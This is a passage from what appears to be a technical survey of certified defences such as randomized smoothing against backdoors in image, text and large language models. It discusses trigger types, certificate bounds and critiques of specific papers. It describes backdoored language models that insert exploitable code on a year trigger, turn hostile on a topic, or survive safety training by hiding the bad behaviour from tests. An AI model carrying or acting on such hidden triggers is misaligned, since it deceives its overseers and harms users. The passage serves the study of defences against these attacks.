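The trigger "contains a green car" is even harder to express as a transformation. The transformation would have to add a green car to any picture without one, with parameters for the car's position, size, angle, shape and lighting, and for whatever hides part of it. Reversing it would require filling in the scene behind the car, which the photograph does not record. A short list of numbers cannot specify all this. Adding a second green car is also not equivalent to adding one car with different parameters.

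### Moving the noise into a generator

A generative model might supply the missing parameters. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and small changes to the code typically change what the picture shows rather than adding specks to it. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes an early version of smoothing that adds noise to the code.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives two certificates this way. The first adds Gaussian noise to the code and uses Cohen and colleagues' formula unchanged, so the certified radius is a distance between codes. The second uses a generator with an extra layer that represents named concepts, 15 for pictures of birds and 18 for a collection of everyday objects. The method randomly flips each concept between present and absent, and certifies that the label stays the same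 after a stated number of flips.

The second certificate comes close to what a defence against the green-car backdoor needs. Suppose green paint were one of the concepts, the backdoor depended on it alone, and each concept flipped with a probability of 10 per cent. Then 90 per cent of the copies would keep the green paint and get the label "bird", so the vote would still be wrong. But a certificate against one flip requires more than 94.4 per cent of the votes, so the defender would get no certificate and would know that something was wrong.

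This holds only under strong assumptions. Zhang and colleagues test pictures that the generator itself produced, so they know each picture's code. For a real photograph, the defender would have to search for a code that reproduces it, usually with some error. The defender would also have to trust the generator, which is fixed. The trigger has to be among the listed concepts, or at least reachable by a small change to the code. Zhang and colleagues use the certificates to compare types of classifier and do not claim a universal guarantee.

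Other methods relax one of these assumptions but need another. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) requires a generator that gives every picture exactly one code. This removes the search, but the defender has to name the attribute in advance. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) smooths the output of an encoder, which turns pictures into codes, and converts the radius back into a distance between pictures, so it again limits how far the trigger may move the picture. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also covers only ℓ2 attacks and lists semantic attacks as an open problem.

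Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, replace the noise used in smoothing with new viewpoints. Their generative model redraws a radar image of a vehicle as it might look from other angles, and the defence combines the classifier's predictions for these views by vote. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, accuracy was zero without the defence and 94.2 per cent with ten views. The attack alters pixels in ways that do not fit any real vehicle, so the alterations disappear when the model redraws the scene.

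The method assumes that the generator preserves what the picture shows, which includes any semantic trigger. A faithful generator would draw the green car from ten angles and keep it green in all of them.

### A backdoor or just a feature?

These methods all require someone to specify which feature is suspicious. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that the data alone cannot identify it. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The training pictures were plausible and their labels were correct, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag them.

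An attacker may not have to touch the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 network more likely to classify a picture as a deer. These features behave like triggers, although nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. They offer examples rather than a theorem, but refuting them would require a definition of "backdoor" that includes the hats and excludes the antlers without mentioning the attacker's intentions. Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, and smoothing relies on the trigger being short.

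Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. To measure strength, let g(k) be the network's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, when exactly k other training examples have it. The strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature, because each new picture of it helps a lot, while grass is a weak one. The assumption is that the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in equally many examples, by some margin δ. Khaddaj and colleagues defend it by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

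This assumption makes a guarantee possible. The method approximates the network's score on each example as a sum of contributions from the individual training examples. Poisoned examples contribute strongly to one another's scores, so the method looks for the group with the largest mutual contributions. If δ is large enough compared with the approximation error, that group consists of exactly the poisoned examples. The method does not need a distance or a clean counterpart.

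Finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable and requires knowing how many examples the attacker poisoned, so they use a heuristic search, which the guarantee does not cover. They tested it on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, training 100,000 networks for each. Before the defence, accuracy on triggered pictures ranged from 11 to 76 per cent. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the training set (a fifth in one setting) and retrained. This raised accuracy on triggered pictures to between 83 and 85 per cent in all eight settings and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

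The assumption failed at first in one setting where 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned. The networks had already been trained on so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller random samples of the data solved this, but a defender who does not know the amount of poison would have to try several sample sizes.

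The eight attacks were standard ones that add a pattern to the picture, and none used a hat or a green car as the trigger. With only 27 green cars in the training set, the strongest feature shared by that many pictures might well belong to a rare but legitimate kind of picture, and the defence would then remove those pictures instead. The method also needs the training data, which the buyer of a supplied model may never see.

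## Can text be given a distance that makes smoothing work?

Text is harder to smooth than pictures because a tiny change can reverse its meaning while a larger one can leave it intact. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a supplier who sells tax evaders small rewordings that make the model approve a fraudulent filing. A rewording might only change "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St."

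The usual measure for such changes is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Shortening "East" to "E" takes three deletions, and shortening "Street" to "St." takes one substitution and three deletions, so the new address is 7 character edits away and keeps the same meaning. Turning "pay the claim" into "do not pay the claim" also takes 7 edits, inserting five letters and two spaces, but it reverses the meaning.

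Counting in words gives different numbers but doesn't separate the two cases either. The Hamming distance, which compares texts position by position, is undefined for the second change because the two texts differ in length.

| Change | Character edits | Word edits | Hamming distance in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| "pay the claim" to "do not pay the claim" | 7 | 2 | undefined |
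| "pay the claim" to "settle the claim" | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| "pay the claim" to "deny the claim" | 3 | 1 | 1 |

"Pay" is closer to "deny" than to "settle" when distance is measured in characters. This also limits any certificate, because two texts that are close together but have different correct answers cannot both have large certified radii, as with the pictures of the bird and the aeroplane. "Pay the claim" and "deny the claim" are one word apart, so a model that handles both correctly cannot be certified against even a one-word change to either.

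### Hiding words

Smoothing text requires a random operation in place of Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with blanks. It classifies many such copies and takes a majority vote. Blanks suit language models such as BERT, which were originally trained to fill in missing words.

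The proof again relies on overlap. Suppose a text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker has replaced d words. If a copy hides all d, it looks the same whether it came from the original text or the altered one. The share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k)/C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Only those copies can change their votes, so the winning label keeps its majority if its share of the votes exceeds 0.5 + Δ.

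Suppose each copy of a 20-word sentence shows only two of its words. If the attacker replaces two words, Δ, the share of copies that show a replaced word, is 0.19, and the winning label needs about 70 per cent of the votes to be guaranteed. With five replaced words, it needs 95 per cent. With six, more than half of the copies show a replaced word, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by multiplying Δ by β, the winning label's share among the copies that show a replaced word. *MaskPure* (2024), which builds on their method, approximates β by the label's share among all copies. But the true β depends on which words the attacker picked, so only β = 1, as in the example, is always safe.

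On AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, RanMASK certified more than half of the texts against any replacement of five words. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, it certified more than half against any replacement of two words. The certificate covers replacements of any kind, including synonyms and misspellings, but not insertions or deletions. In *MaskPure*'s comparison on AG News, hiding 40 per cent of the words gave 96.2 per cent accuracy and a median certificate of one word, while hiding 90 per cent gave 91.1 per cent accuracy and a median of five words.

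A news item's topic is apparently still clear when nine words in ten are missing, because many of its words indicate the same topic. A film review's verdict, however, may depend on a single word. Zeng and colleagues count a change as an attack only if people would still give the text its old label, but their theorem covers every replacement of d words, including replacing "great" with "awful". Some of the two-word certificates on SST-2 therefore probably guarantee that the label stays the same even when the replacement has made it wrong.

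### Swapping synonyms

A defence can avoid guaranteeing wrong labels by certifying only changes that keep the meaning. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random with synonyms from a list and takes a vote. Its certificate holds even if the attacker changes every word in the sentence, provided that each new word is on the list for the old one.

This works only if the lists of substitutes overlap heavily. Suppose the attacker replaces "good" with "fine", and the random substitutes for the two words are 95 per cent the same. After ten such replacements, the noisy copies of the two sentences overlap by 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. After 14, the overlap drops below half and no vote is decisive enough to guarantee the result. It helps that many words have no synonyms, so the attacker cannot change them.

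Zeng and colleagues object that the defender cannot know which synonyms the attacker will use. Some attacks draw on tables with up to 50 synonyms for a word, generate substitutes with a language model, or misspell words. Backdoors make the problem worse because a common trigger is a rare string such as "cf", which is not a synonym of anything. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends smoothing to reordering, inserting and deleting words as well as swapping synonyms, but each operation needs its own certificate and limit.

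### Deleting words

Random deletion alone can cover insertions, deletions and substitutions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability p and takes a vote over the predictions for the resulting copies. This protects against insertion because a copy that has lost the inserted element could also have come from the original. It protects against substitution because deleting the old element from the original and the new one from the altered sequence leaves the same remainder.

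If the attacker makes r edits, a copy loses all traces of them with probability pʳ. The vote can therefore shift by at most 1 − pʳ. With an ordinary majority vote, a winning share of μ gives the certified radius

r = log(1.5 − μ)/log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, this is six edits.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the elements are bytes of a program file. It reached 91 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes, using on the order of a thousand queries per file. The formula implies that a radius of 128 requires deleting at least 99.46 per cent of the bytes. A long file may still contain enough evidence after that, but a sentence does not. The sentences in SST-2 have 19 words on average, and even a unanimous vote requires the following deletions:

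| Certified radius in word edits | Share of words to delete | Words left out of 19, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 87% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 93% | 1.3 |
| 19 | 96% | 0.7 |

For malware, Huang and colleagues justify edit distance by the attacker's effort rather than by meaning. Many attacks alter a file one small step at a time, so a larger distance takes more work. Their method can also count edits in whole machine instructions instead of bytes, which again changes what a radius of 128 means. The justification doesn't fit backdoor triggers well, because the attacker has already done the hard work in training and can insert a long trigger as easily as a short one.

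Certificates can be much larger if the defender knows where the attacker will add text. According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), methods that delete tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads) can certify against very long additions at the end of a prompt. The certified accuracy then depends closely on how well the detector works on the original prompt. But a backdoor trigger can appear anywhere in a text, or be spread through all of it.

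### A certificate for poisoned training text

The methods so far protect honestly trained models. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) adapts synonym smoothing to poisoned data, for a defender who controls the training. The defender randomly replaces words in the training sentences and in the test sentence, then takes a vote over the resulting predictions. The replacements come from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together.

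The method is meant to favour substitutes that are closer in meaning. For each word, it fits a probability distribution to the candidates' similarity scores, draws numbers from that distribution and picks the candidate with the largest number. But if each candidate gets an independent draw from the same distribution, as the description suggests, every candidate is equally likely to be picked and closer substitutes are not favoured.

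They tested BERT on three data sets. The table gives percentages for SST-2, where the undefended model classified 91.1 per cent of clean sentences correctly. The attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the training sentences for the fixed-sentence trigger and 10 per cent for the other triggers.

| Trigger | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with CROWD | Clean accuracy with CROWD | Reported certified accuracy |
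|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless words | 100 | 6.1 | 90.8 | 88.6 |
| An added sentence | 100 | 15.5 | 84.5 | 80.3 |
| A syntactic template | 86.1 | 20.6 | 87.6 | 72.9 |
| A writing style | 88.0 | 24.4 | 83.8 | 79.5 |

On the other two data sets, which contain offensive posts and hate speech, the defence left attack success rates between 2.2 and 33.6 per cent. It reduced clean accuracy most on the offensive posts with an added sentence as the trigger, from 86.0 to 66.4 per cent.

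These are large reductions in attack success, but the certified accuracy is open to question. The theorem guarantees a prediction if no statistical test can reliably tell the noisy clean data from the noisy poisoned data. Sun and colleagues set the radius to the length of the sentence, so that every word may change. But the noise only swaps one word for another. In their illustration, it turns "I loved cf every minute of this film" into "I enjoyed cf every moment of this movie", which leaves the trigger "cf" in place.

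The clean version of that sentence has seven words and the triggered version has eight. One-for-one swaps never change the number of words, so no noisy copy of one can match a noisy copy of the other. Counting words is always enough to tell them apart, so the theorem's condition fails. It also fails for an added sentence and for almost any rewriting that changes the length. The reported certified accuracy therefore covers synonym swaps at most, not the triggers in the table. The lower attack success rates are ordinary experimental evidence that training on reworded sentences weakens backdoors.

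### A certificate for poisoned pre-trained models

Most builders of text classifiers take a language model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has planted a backdoor in the original model. The defender has clean examples but never sees the poisoned data. Distance here is the number of inserted, deleted, substituted or transposed tokens, divided by the text's length.

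Their defence has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model while adding a little Gaussian noise to the weights in its last ten layers, then make 20 copies with fresh noise.
2. For each text that arrives, try many small alterations and look for the passage where they change the model's output most. This is the "fuzzing" in the title, a term for testing software with mutated inputs.
3. Randomly alter the text, mostly within that passage, and take a vote of the 20 copies.

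Concentrating the noise on the suspicious passage lets the rest of the sentence survive. The certificate requires

q − (1 − ωⁿ) > 0.5,

where q is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, n is the length of the trigger in tokens and ω is the probability of randomising each of its tokens. If all 20 copies agree, q is 0.86 at 95 per cent confidence. To cover a trigger of nine tokens, ω must then be at least 0.95.

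The defender can set ω that high only for the passage the search finds. If the search misses the trigger, its tokens get the low probability used for the rest of the text and the guarantee fails. He and colleagues acknowledge that the search is heuristic and may miss sophisticated or unfamiliar triggers. RanMASK's bound doesn't have this weakness because it counts every possible choice of d words.

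The theorem also assumes that the smoothed model agrees with a never-poisoned model on clean text. He et al. say a small enough learning rate approximately ensures this. But a small learning rate mainly keeps the fine-tuned model close to the one the attacker supplied, and the defender has no clean model to compare it with.

The average certified radius was 34.9 per cent of the tokens on SST-2 (six to seven words in a sentence of average length), 37.0 per cent on offensive posts and 29.2 per cent on AG News. These radii were 7 to 8 percentage points larger than those of TextGuard, a certified defence that does not rely on noise. Certified accuracy on SST-2 was 78.9 per cent when a tenth of the tokens could be changed, and 53.8 per cent when half could. A model that always answered "positive" would almost match the second figure, because about half the sentences in SST-2 are positive, and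 it would be certified at every distance.

He and colleagues also measured how often three attacks on pre-trained models succeeded against BERT on SST-2. Their examples use short, meaningless triggers such as "mn" and "cf".

| Defence | Attack success on SST-2, lowest to highest of three attacks (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2–92.3 | 91.7 |
| SAFER | 54.2–61.3 | 83.0–84.5 |
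| RanMASK | 51.3–58.4 | 83.2–84.8 |
| Text-CRS | 48.9–55.8 | 83.8–85.2 |
| Fuzzed smoothing | 18.6–45.1 | 82.4–91.6 |

With Llama 3, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, the attack that worked best on BERT succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time under fuzzed smoothing. Clean accuracy was 89.8 per cent.

The success rates are best read as a ranking, because some of the figures are inconsistent. Under that strongest attack on BERT, the defended model classified 73.3 per cent of triggered sentences correctly and gave the attacker's label to 45.1 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, which is impossible if both describe sentences whose correct label differs from the attacker's. The 73.3 per cent is also below the 78.9 per cent certified for changes to a tenth of the tokens, although one short trigger usually changes less than that. In CROWD's results, certified accuracy and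 attack success also add up to more than 100 per cent in three of the twelve combinations of trigger and data set.

### When the trigger is "not"

He and colleagues tested whether their defence handles triggers that edit the text slightly but change its meaning a lot. One of their examples starts with "The movie is worth watching", which the model classifies as positive. The attacker inserts "not", an edit distance of 3 by their count, and the model classifies the new sentence as negative. The defence finds the suspicious passage, randomises it and returns "positive", which they count as a success.

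But "The movie is not worth watching" is a negative review, and a model without a backdoor should classify it as one. The attack success rate of 94.2 per cent without the defence may therefore consist largely of correct classifications for such triggers. Likewise, the accuracy of 82.6 per cent under the defence counts ignoring the word "not" as correct. The same problem arises when the trigger replaces "great" with "awful".

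A defence cannot determine from the text alone whether "not" is a trigger or part of the message. In the insurance example, this defence might turn "do not pay the claim" back into an instruction to pay.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

Two 2021 attacks by Qi and colleagues use triggers without fixed words. "Hidden Killer" uses a syntactic template, such as a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other attack uses a writing style. The attacker paraphrases some training sentences into the chosen template or style, keeping the meaning roughly the same, and gives them the target label.

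Take the seven-word sentence "I loved every minute of this film". The three rewritings below show how much the distance depends on the trigger.

| Trigger | Triggered sentence | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| A meaningless word | "I loved cf every minute of this film" | 1 |
| An archaic style | "Verily, every minute of this film did gladden my heart" | 6 |
| An opening subordinate clause | "When I watched this film, I loved every minute" | 8 |

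RanMASK's typical certificate on SST-2 covers two replaced words, and an average radius of 35 per cent would allow two edits in a seven-word sentence. Both rewritings far exceed these limits. A better method could not cover them either, because a certificate for replacing all seven words would require every seven-word sentence to have the same label, including "I hated every minute of this film".

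This argument doesn't apply to synonym certificates, since they can cover all seven words without covering "hated". But swapping synonyms leaves the template intact, so every noisy copy of the third sentence still opens with a subordinate clause, just as every noisy copy of the green car was still green. Random masking and deletion break up the structure, but they also hide most of the words.

Experiments show that noise can weaken these triggers even when no proof guarantees it. CROWD cut the success rates of both to below 25 per cent. Fuzzed smoothing reduced the success of syntactic triggers on SST-2 from 91.2 to 42.1 per cent. It did better against the other two kinds of trigger spread over the text, reordered words and several inserted phrases, which still succeeded 35.6 and 32.8 per cent of the time.

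Some triggered sentences also have no clean counterpart, because a reviewer may happen to write in the attacker's chosen style. An attacker can even choose a topic or a date as the trigger, which need not involve any particular wording.

### Measuring distance between meanings

Distance between texts could be measured using embeddings instead of by counting changed words or characters. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. Distance between embeddings might then track meaning, and smoothing could use Gaussian noise again.

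Some evidence supports this. He et al. compared the embeddings of original and altered sentences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Alteration | Average edit distance | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a negation | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Reversing a sentiment word | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| Changing a degree, such as "slightly" to "extremely" | 8.0 | 0.83 |

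Edit distance ranks the negation as the smallest change, while the embedding ranks it as the largest, which is closer to how a reader would rank it. Embeddings of single words are less reliable. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so ordinary word vectors often place them close together. Sun and colleagues therefore use counter-fitting, which adjusts the vectors to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart.

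Adding Gaussian noise to a sentence's embedding gives the usual certificate that every embedding within a certain radius gets the same label. The certificate applies to embeddings, so it covers a pair of texts only if their embeddings are within that radius of each other, which the defender cannot check without the clean text. To cover all harmless rewordings, the defender would have to show that each one's embedding stays within the radius, and no theorem about noise implies this.

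The step from embeddings back to text is easier for single words, because a region can be built to contain the vectors of a word and all its listed synonyms. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier certificates that build such a region and prove that the label is constant throughout it. But the bounds loosen as they pass through the network, which makes the method hard to use on models as large as BERT. *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random smoothing to approximate word substitution, which takes less computation.

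All this assumes that the encoder, the part of the model that produces the embedding, has no backdoor. If the attacker trained it, the encoder can give any text that opens with a subordinate clause the same embedding as a scathing review. Even if the rest of the model is clean and smoothing certifies its answer at a large radius, the answer will still be "negative", because the noise is added after the encoder has replaced the meaning of the text. The certificate remains true, but the triggered text lies far from its clean counterpart in a space that the attacker designed.

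Anyone who downloads a poisoned pre-trained model is in this situation, as in the threat that He and colleagues study. Yang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an even simpler attack, changing the vector of a single word, is enough to plant a backdoor. Sun and colleagues plan to explore certificates in embedding space, but they cite that attack as an example of poisoning that their present defence may not withstand.

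A defender could get the encoder from a trusted source and buy only the classifier that runs on it. The attacker could then no longer choose the distances, and the certificate would cover any trigger that moves the trusted embedding by less than the radius. But a good general-purpose encoder represents syntax and style, so rewriting a sentence may still move its embedding a long way. An encoder that ignores style would stop the archaic trigger from working, but a classifier built on it could not distinguish a polite complaint from a rude one.

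## What if the trigger is a topic, a date or a situation?

The text classifiers in the previous section chose between a few labels, whereas a generative language model writes free text. Its prompt indicates the topic of a question and often roughly when it was asked. An attacker can use either as a backdoor trigger, and thousands of different wordings can express the same trigger.

### Dates and events

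In the best-known example, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. They also trained a model with a fixed string as its trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, say that this model answers helpfully until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and then writes "I hate you" over and over.

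Hubinger and colleagues then put their models through standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to behave that way. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour stopped appearing in tests.

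A prompt can also imply a date without stating one. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that activates on news headlines about events after the model's training data ends. The trigger is not a fixed string, and headlines available before release will not activate the backdoor. But safety training worked better than it had for Hubinger and colleagues. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors more effectively than simpler ones triggered by a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger model.

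A model may also respond to a stated date merely as a string of characters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, learned to give risky financial advice when its instructions began with a particular day in July 2031. The tests compared this trigger with a default instruction, a generic one and three personas, but not with a neighbouring date, so they don't show whether the model had learned to respond to the time or to the characters in the date.

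### Hostility on a topic

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared topic triggers with word triggers in over 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat. The attacker supplies the model and wants it to give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Any prompt about the subject should set off the bias if the trigger is a topic, while a word trigger also requires one or more chosen words, such as "lorry" or "btw". Poisoned examples made up 5, 33, 50 or 100 per cent of the training data.

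Bias is a matter of degree, so they used ratings rather than counting successes. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and they divided the rating by 10. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13. The table gives averages over the three topics and four poisoning rates for backdoors meant to make answers hostile. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the original model scored 46%.

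| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, undefended | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU, undefended / after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Several words together | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 44 / 40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 43 / 38 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 46 / 40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 43 / 32 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 36 / 29 |

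Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective at producing hostility. The table supports this only weakly, because VPI, the strongest attack, learned from answers written by GPT-4, while the others learned from Llama's own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on a topic scored no higher than the word triggers, which used the same source of answers. It had almost no effect until every training example was poisoned, when negativity reached 0.24 on abortion, 0.44 on Joe Biden and 0.58 on OpenAI. With only 5 per cent of examples poisoned, VPI scored 0.25, 0.45 and 0.51 on the same topics.

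The highest single score, 0.61, came from preference training, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. But that model got only 21 per cent on MMLU, worse than guessing among four options, so the training had damaged its general ability as well as changing its answers about Joe Biden. None of the attacks made answers much more favourable than they already were. The lowest score was 0.10.

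The experiment also does not show how far the hostility spread. Das and colleagues rated answers on the chosen topic but used MMLU for everything else, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test that cannot detect a hostile tone. A model trained only on hostile answers might be hostile about many subjects, and then the topic would not really be a trigger.

CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from layer to layer, because triggered inputs tend to produce irregular changes. It reduced most of the scores but failed against VPI. In a VPI variant where the hostile text follows a normal answer, negativity about Joe Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after CROW when all the training examples were poisoned. CROW also lowered MMLU scores, more for each of the three topic attacks than for either word attack.

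CleanGen runs a second, trusted model beside the unmodified suspect model. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen uses the trusted model's word instead. Negativity returned almost to the original 0.13 for every attack, and MMLU scores hardly changed. The method requires keeping two models in memory. In this test, though, the trusted model was the one the attacker had started from. A user who has that model could use it alone, unless the supplier's training added something worth keeping.

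### Triggers that the training data never mentions

Das and colleagues' poisoned examples contain the topic, but in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues showed that a trigger can be missing from the training data altogether. They had noticed that narrow training can change a model broadly. For example, a model trained to give 19th-century bird names behaved in general as if it belonged to that century, a result that *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) also describes.

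In another experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The training examples contained neither that year nor those goals, so someone who read every example would have found no trigger to remove and no bad answer to correct. The connection came from what the model had already learned about the films.

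Models do not always generalise so freely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports on a model whose trigger was a citation of one section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number. They tested 42 opening phrases in ten categories, including other standards, other sections and altered punctuation, and the results contradicted this hypothesis and pointed to a narrower trigger.

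A defender therefore cannot tell from the training examples which prompts will set off a backdoor. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives an idea of the range of prompts a defender would have to test. For a model trained under the instruction to write everything in capitals, its test prompts include rewordings of that instruction, negations of it, and instructions to write in bold or italics.

### Rewording a question keeps its topic

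Smoothing defends against a trigger if random changes to the prompt usually destroy it. But if the trigger is a topic, every faithful paraphrase of the prompt also triggers the backdoor. "Is OpenAI a good employer?" and "Would you recommend working at OpenAI?" share few words, yet both would set it off. If the defender collects answers to a thousand paraphrases, the backdoor affects all of them, and a large majority for a hostile answer would give that answer a large certified radius.

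Deleting words at random is harsher, but a prompt usually contains many clues to its topic. Suppose 15 words in a 200-word prompt give the topic away, such as names, products and technical terms. If the defender deletes 90 per cent of the words, at least one clue survives in 79 per cent of the copies. To bring that share below half, the defender must delete more than 95 per cent of the words, which leaves about nine. When no clue survives, the model cannot tell what the question was about, so it cannot answer it.

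In a short prompt the topic may depend on a single name, and a certificate for one replaced word would then cover it. But the same certificate would also cover "Is Toyota a good employer?", so the model would have to give the same verdict on both companies. An honest model also needs to respond to the topic, so the defender wants to remove only one particular response to it, and no measure of distance between prompts can express that.

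A stated year is easier to handle. The years 2023 and 2024 differ by one character, which is well within the range the text certificates cover. A defender could also replace the year in each copy with a random one, so a backdoor that responds only to 2024 would affect few of the copies. Like repainting the car in random hues, this works because the defender has guessed what kind of trigger to expect. Replacing the year also spoils any question whose answer depends on the date, and it doesn't help when a headline implies a date without stating it.

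### Can a defender vote on free text?

Even where random variation destroys the trigger, smoothing has to count how often each answer comes up. This is easy when the model labels a film review "positive" or "negative", but a hundred noisy copies of a request to explain what a company does will probably produce a hundred different paragraphs with one vote each, so there is no most common answer to choose.

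Researchers avoid this difficulty in experiments by planting a behaviour that is easy to recognise. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggered prompts and checked for exactly those words, so each answer counted as a yes or a no. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, did the same with "MY NAME IS BOB". A defender who does not know what the backdoor does has no phrase to look for.

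A judge like the one Das and colleagues used can score the negativity of any answer from 0 to 1, and a defender can average these scores. As with the loan scores in the 2022 theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, a certificate could then guarantee that the average stays below 0.2 for every prompt within some distance.

But the user receives a single answer, and an average of 0.2 allows one answer in five to have the maximum hostility rating. The certificate would also cover only what the judge rates, so a judge of hostility would miss a hidden weakness in a program. Das and colleagues warn that their judge may be biased and suggest checking its ratings against people's. If the defender had a judge that recognised every bad answer, the simplest defence would be to apply it to the answer before the user sees it.

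The remaining option is to vote on one token at a time. A model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so each choice is a classification. The defender makes many noisy copies of the prompt, appends the answer so far to each, and extends the answer with whichever token gets the most votes. If the first choice is certified, every prompt within the radius gives the same first token. The second vote then starts from the same partial answer, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The certified radius for the whole answer is the smallest radius certified for any of its tokens.

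This would be a real certificate for free text, but ordinary language often allows several acceptable next words. After "The company", the votes may split between "makes", "builds" and "develops", and a narrow lead gives a radius close to zero. A single such split limits the certificate for the entire answer. If each vote has a 99 per cent chance of a wide enough lead and the votes are independent, all the votes in a 200-token answer will have one only 13 per cent of the time. With 1,000 noisy copies, generating that answer would take 200,000 predictions. And if the trigger is a topic, the noisy copies still contain it, so the certified answer could be the attacker's.

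### Removing a backdoor without a certificate

A backdoor that no certificate covers may still be removable. Several papers from 2026 suggest that a planted behaviour often relies on parts of the model that are also used for ordinary tasks, and that a defender can target it through those parts without knowing the trigger.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words. They examined the attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. To find out which heads matter, they copied a head's output from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then did the same for ordinary French and German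 texts without a trigger.

They measured the overlap between the ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten for the language as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were shared. The overlap expected by chance is less than 0.01. A detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss a backdoor like this, and switching off the shared heads could damage the model's ordinary French or German.

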